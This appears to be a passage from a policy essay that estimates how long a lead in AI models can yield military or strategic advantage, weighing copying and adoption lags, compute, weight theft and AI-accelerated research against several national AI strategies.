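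AI is also only partly software. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, pointed out that an algorithm spreads as software once it exists but takes a great deal of hardware to create, though he expected it to need far less computing power once trained. That holds for the recognition software in a drone, but serving a frontier model to thousands of analysts or agents takes large data centres. Dotterrer accepts that hardware is still needed: "The recipe may be free, but every organization still needs its own kitchen." His claim that leading laboratories publish their methods in detail fits Chinese open-weight developers better than OpenAI, which withheld even the size of GPT-4 in 2023. Followers still caught up within months, so the secrecy seems to have delayed them little.

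When a follower matches last spring's best model, the leader loses its monopoly on that model's capabilities, but by then it has a better model, so its lead isn't "gone". A strategy that needs exclusive control of a particular capability leaves only months to use it. But a strategy that needs its holder to be ahead on some future date can still work even if followers copy each model quickly, provided the leader keeps improving its models.

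In 2018, Horowitz thought the speed of copying would depend on whether military AI grew out of commercial AI. If it did, he expected it to spread quickly, with many countries close behind the leader, as in the competition over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. If the important uses had no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, he expected copying to be slow and the first adopter to gain more. He noted that even software with a civilian counterpart may need protection against jamming and hacking before an army can trust it. The frontier models of 2026 are commercial products, so they fit the fast scenario, but the military systems built around them mostly fit the slow one.

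### How long can a leader use its lead?

A lead in models becomes a military advantage only while the leader is using a capability at scale and its rival is not. Suppose that the leader obtains a capability in month 0 and the follower matches it L months later. If the leader needs A₁ months to adopt it and the follower needs A₂, the leader starts using it in month A₁ and the follower in month L + A₂. The leader's usable window is the difference:

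usable window = L + A₂ − A₁

The numbers in the table are illustrative. The leader's adoption lag is 24 months throughout. That is near the bottom of the range for automatic lock-on in Ukraine, so an army at peace would probably take longer. A copying lag of seven months is close to the present gap between Chinese and American models. One month represents a rival that steals the model, and 18 months is the midpoint of the range of leads that Anthropic thinks better policy could secure.

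| Follower's adoption lag | Window if L = 1 | Window if L = 7 | Window if L = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | −11 | −5 | 6 |
| 24 months | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| 48 months | 25 | 31 | 42 |

A negative window means that the follower uses the capability first. This has happened before with technologies that all the rivals had. According to Horowitz, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly. In 1940 Britain and France had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but lost the Battle of France because Germany used them better.

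With a copying lag of seven months, the window closes if the follower can adopt in 17 months or less. The follower's adoption lag matters more in this table than the copying lag, partly because the table covers a wider range of adoption lags. That range is wide because nobody has a good figure for how long China's armed forces will take to use AI at scale, whereas analysts have measured the gap in models many times.

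Slow adoption erases a lead in AI when the leader is slower than its rival. If both sides take two years to adopt a new AI system, the leader is still seven months ahead when they finish. *The Cipher Brief*, an American national security publication, therefore went too far in June 2026 when it called a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

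Dotterrer thinks that is the danger. He cites Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who argues that China's system for moving civilian technology into its forces is designed to shorten the delay. The Pentagon has responded by ordering its staff to integrate commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Dotterrer describes an obstacle that this order won't remove. The Army sends promising officers to study AI, but they return too late for the posts that lead to promotion and do worse in their careers than other officers. These officers know how to fit a general model to a military problem, which is the part of AI that rivals cannot download.

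A country's armed forces may also lack access to its best model. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks. After it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Cipher Brief also reports that OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access only through the cloud, so its models can't be built into weapons or run on equipment that has lost its connection. In both cases, the armed forces' lead is smaller than the country's lead in models.

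The calculation assumes an army starts from nothing with each capability, but an army does much of the work only once. After it has secure computers, clean data and staff who trust the software, replacing one model with the next could take weeks. If the leader cut its adoption lag to one month while the follower still needed 12, the window would be 7 + 12 − 1 = 18 months. If both cut it to one month, the window would be seven months. A follower can also shorten its lag by training its units early on a slightly weaker model. As both armies gain experience, the window should approach the seven-month copying lag.

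### Stolen weights and scarce chips

A thief who copied a model's weights could use them almost immediately, which was never possible with a stolen weapon design. In the table, theft cuts the window against an equally fast adopter from seven months to one. Against a follower that needs four years to adopt, it cuts the window from 31 months to 25, which hardly matters. Theft therefore does the most damage when the rival adopts quickly or the model takes little preparation to use.

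A rival with an equally good model may still lack the computing power to run it widely. According to Dotterrer, the United States has more than 4,000 data centres and China about 400, and the largest American companies spend five times as much on AI infrastructure as the largest Chinese ones. The number of data centres is a crude measure, because some are hundreds of times larger than others, but the United States is also estimated to have nine times as much AI computing power as China.

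Dotterrer expects the advantage to shrink. China has more than twice as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States and is adding it 15 times as fast. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, though this decision has so far mattered less than he feared. The Cipher Brief reported that by June 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but none had been delivered because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic chipmakers.

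The advantage also depends on who can direct the chips. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, proposes two ways to measure this. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity running. A country with most of the world's AI chips in commercial hands could have high National Inference Compute but take a long time to mobilize it.

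Data centres help much less near the front, because ships, aircraft and forward bases may lose their connection in a war. Dotterrer argues that even a very capable model in Virginia is of no use to a unit that can't reach it. Forces at the front need models small enough to run on the hardware they carry, so the American lead in computing power is smaller for their weapons than the national totals suggest.

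### Uses that need no army

Some uses of AI skip military adoption almost entirely. A small hacking team or a laboratory that designs materials can start using a better model the day it gets one. If both sides adopt immediately, A₁ and A₂ are close to zero and the window is about equal to the copying lag, currently four to eight months. The long adoption lags in the weapons record are a poor guide to these cases.

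Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for systems that are extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A lead in one such area could matter long before AI is good at everything.

Pruet and colleagues also describe what faster research could do to older weapons. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace, and most of America's new missile submarines would still have decades of planned service left. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast. The experts they cite range from Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of chemistry into 25, to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warn that AI could slow science by keeping bad theories in use.

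If research ran at ten times its ordinary pace, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of ordinary research. But this calculation assumes that the follower gets no help from its own models until they match the leader's. A rival seven months behind would have a slightly weaker model that also sped up its research. And after a laboratory found a better way to detect submarines, its navy would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea, so the adoption lag would still apply.

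### AI that speeds up AI research

The biggest difference between AI and the weapons in the record is that AI models increasingly help to build their successors, while a Predator did not help engineers design the next Predator. That help might let a leader in AI pull further ahead instead of losing its lead.

Two leading companies published evidence on the question in autumn 2026. OpenAI released *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a follow-up report in November. In October, Google released its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers its Google DeepMind laboratory.

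| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Main measures | How much researchers use AI agents and how often the agents succeed | An internal index of model capability and the human share in code changes |
| Finding | By August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday; in October they completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, against 23 per cent in March | No significant speed-up; the index had risen at a steady rate |
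| Human role | People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | People had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes |
| Explanation or caveat | Overall progress probably lags behind these measures, and computing power is a limit | More computing power and organisational investment explain Argon's above-trend score |

OpenAI's results were also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75 per cent of the time at complex coding for the systems that run finished models.

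The two companies' findings are compatible because OpenAI mostly measured activity, while Google measured results. A laboratory can run many more experiments without improving its models faster if it is short of chips or of people who can judge which results matter. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to limit progress.

In an interview at the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build better AI, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google's pace of progress may have changed within weeks, or he may have meant the faster release schedule, which does not require faster progress. Google's measured trend deserves more weight than a remark in an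 interview, but it only runs to October.

Whether faster research widens a lead depends on how the speed-up is shared. Measure progress in "ordinary months", each equal to what a laboratory achieved in a month before AI agents helped. If the follower starts G ordinary months behind, the leader works at m times the old speed and the follower at n times, then after T months

gap = G + (m − n) × T

Suppose a follower starts six ordinary months behind, and for a year the leader works at 1.5 times the old speed and the follower at 1.25 times. The gap grows to 6 + 0.25 × 12 = 9 ordinary months. But the leader now covers nine ordinary months in six calendar months, so the usual measure of the lead, how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, is still six months even though the leader's advantage has grown by half. If both worked at 1.5 times the old speed, the gap would stay at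 six ordinary months and the measured lag would shrink to four calendar months.

The leader has some reason to expect the larger share because it has better models and more chips. But followers have agents too, and can use American ones. AI may also make copying easier. Pat Fitch of Los Alamos National Laboratory told Pruet and colleagues that AI systems may become capable of rapid reverse engineering. As of late 2026, the evidence makes a modest widening of the lead plausible but does not yet support a runaway lead.

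In 2018 Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country could get far enough ahead in artificial general intelligence to secure its position before others caught up. He said so in a sentence or two of an article about narrower AI, so this is an expert's judgement and not a worked-out case. Pruet and colleagues don't take a side. They distinguish gentle improvement in AI as developers spend more on it from improvement in abrupt jumps, and note that concern about small leads becoming decisive depends on the abrupt case. The steady trend that Google reports fits the gentle case. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a trend measured before such a system exists can't show what would happen afterwards.

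### A verdict on each strategy

The weapon delays give little support to a bid for decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's analysis compares the gap between the leader and its rivals with the length of the takeoff. With a gap of four to eight months, most of the takeoff would have to fit into less than a year. The weapon cases don't show whether AI could improve that fast. The nearest historical case, the American nuclear monopoly, lasted four years and did not lead to American dominance.

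Aschenbrenner's version, in which the United States wins the race by one to two years, does worse. He would spend about six months of that lead on safety. If the rival kept going during that time and adopted AI as fast as the United States, the remaining lead would be 6 to 18 months. If the rival adopted it a year faster, the United States would end up anywhere from 6 months behind to 6 months ahead. These figures are illustrative, but they assume a longer lead than any the United States has now. The strategy could still work if AI could defeat a rival without first being adopted by an army, for instance by disabling the rival's computers. The history of drones doesn't show that it could, so the strategy's supporters would need other evidence.

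The coalition of democracies depends on a lead in chips and a lead in models, and the weapons record supports the first better than the second. Advanced chips resemble jet engines, which China has struggled for decades to make well, so a lead of several years in chips is believable. A lead of 12 to 24 months in models is much less believable while distillation and open publication continue. Chip controls could also encourage a rival industry, as the American refusal to sell drones seems to have done in Turkey, and the Chinese government already prefers domestic chips to Nvidia's.

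The coalition's final step, in which rivals accept its terms, has the weakest support. In the drone market, governments that disliked American conditions bought from China instead. A modest lead may still help to start talks. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in May 2026 that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because "we are in the lead". But he was not a neutral observer, and it is easier to get a rival to talk than to get it to accept the coalition's terms.

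Pacing depends only on the copying lag, because it matters who reaches a dangerous capability first rather than whose army can use it. The long adoption lags in the weapons record therefore don't support pacing. More encouragingly, rivals often copied slowly when the leader had nothing worth copying, as with ground robots before 2024, so a leader that slows down may slow its followers. This pattern supports a delay of months, but hardly the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

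OpenAI's experience suggests that partial restrictions also delay research less than they appear to. In August 2026 it moved work on its Astra model into more secure systems. In the training work it analysed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent the following week, but other models made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. Similar limits on one class of model might mostly redirect research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. These could affect more of the redirected work if they covered research as a whole.

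Alexander's fallback plan, burning the lead, requires the safer companies to know almost exactly how far behind the next company is. Gaps like this have been hard to measure for weapons. Analysts using open sources still can't date China's first armed drone to within four years, even though drones are large enough for satellites to photograph. Companies know more about their competitors than the public does, partly through staff who move between them. But a company that plans to stop at the last moment can't afford to be wrong by even a few months, and estimates for weapons have been off by much more.

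The domestic-first version of Plan A is workable only if an American pause slows China too, or if Beijing agrees to an early freeze while the two countries negotiate. The first Soviet–American agreements to limit strategic weapons took two and a half years to negotiate, from November 1969 to May 1972. If China kept going at full speed, a lead of four to eight months would run out long before talks of that length ended. Drone controls failed once outside suppliers entered the market, which supports the plan's requirement to bring in every major developer.

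Giving defenders a head start is the best supported of these strategies. Attackers who use AI need little preparation, so the time defenders have to spare is roughly the copying lag minus the time they take to install repairs. If the lag is seven months and a browser maker can repair its product and update its users within three, it has four months to spare. A hospital that needs three years to replace its machines would be exposed for 29 months. The strategy is therefore sound for well-maintained software but not enough by itself for old equipment. Defenders can also recover without a lead. Ukraine removed about half of the advantage of Russia's jet-powered drones in roughly five months.

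Deterrence by sabotage needs no lead, so the delays test it only indirectly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that is falling behind to attack because it fears permanent defeat, but a state that usually catches up within months has a reason to wait. Pruet and colleagues argue more generally that a nation is less likely to strike first if it thinks it has time to respond, and that gradual progress gives it less to fear than a sudden jump. Short copying lags therefore make sabotage less necessary and the threat of it less believable. Both effects would reverse if one side's automated research began to pull ahead and the other side found out.
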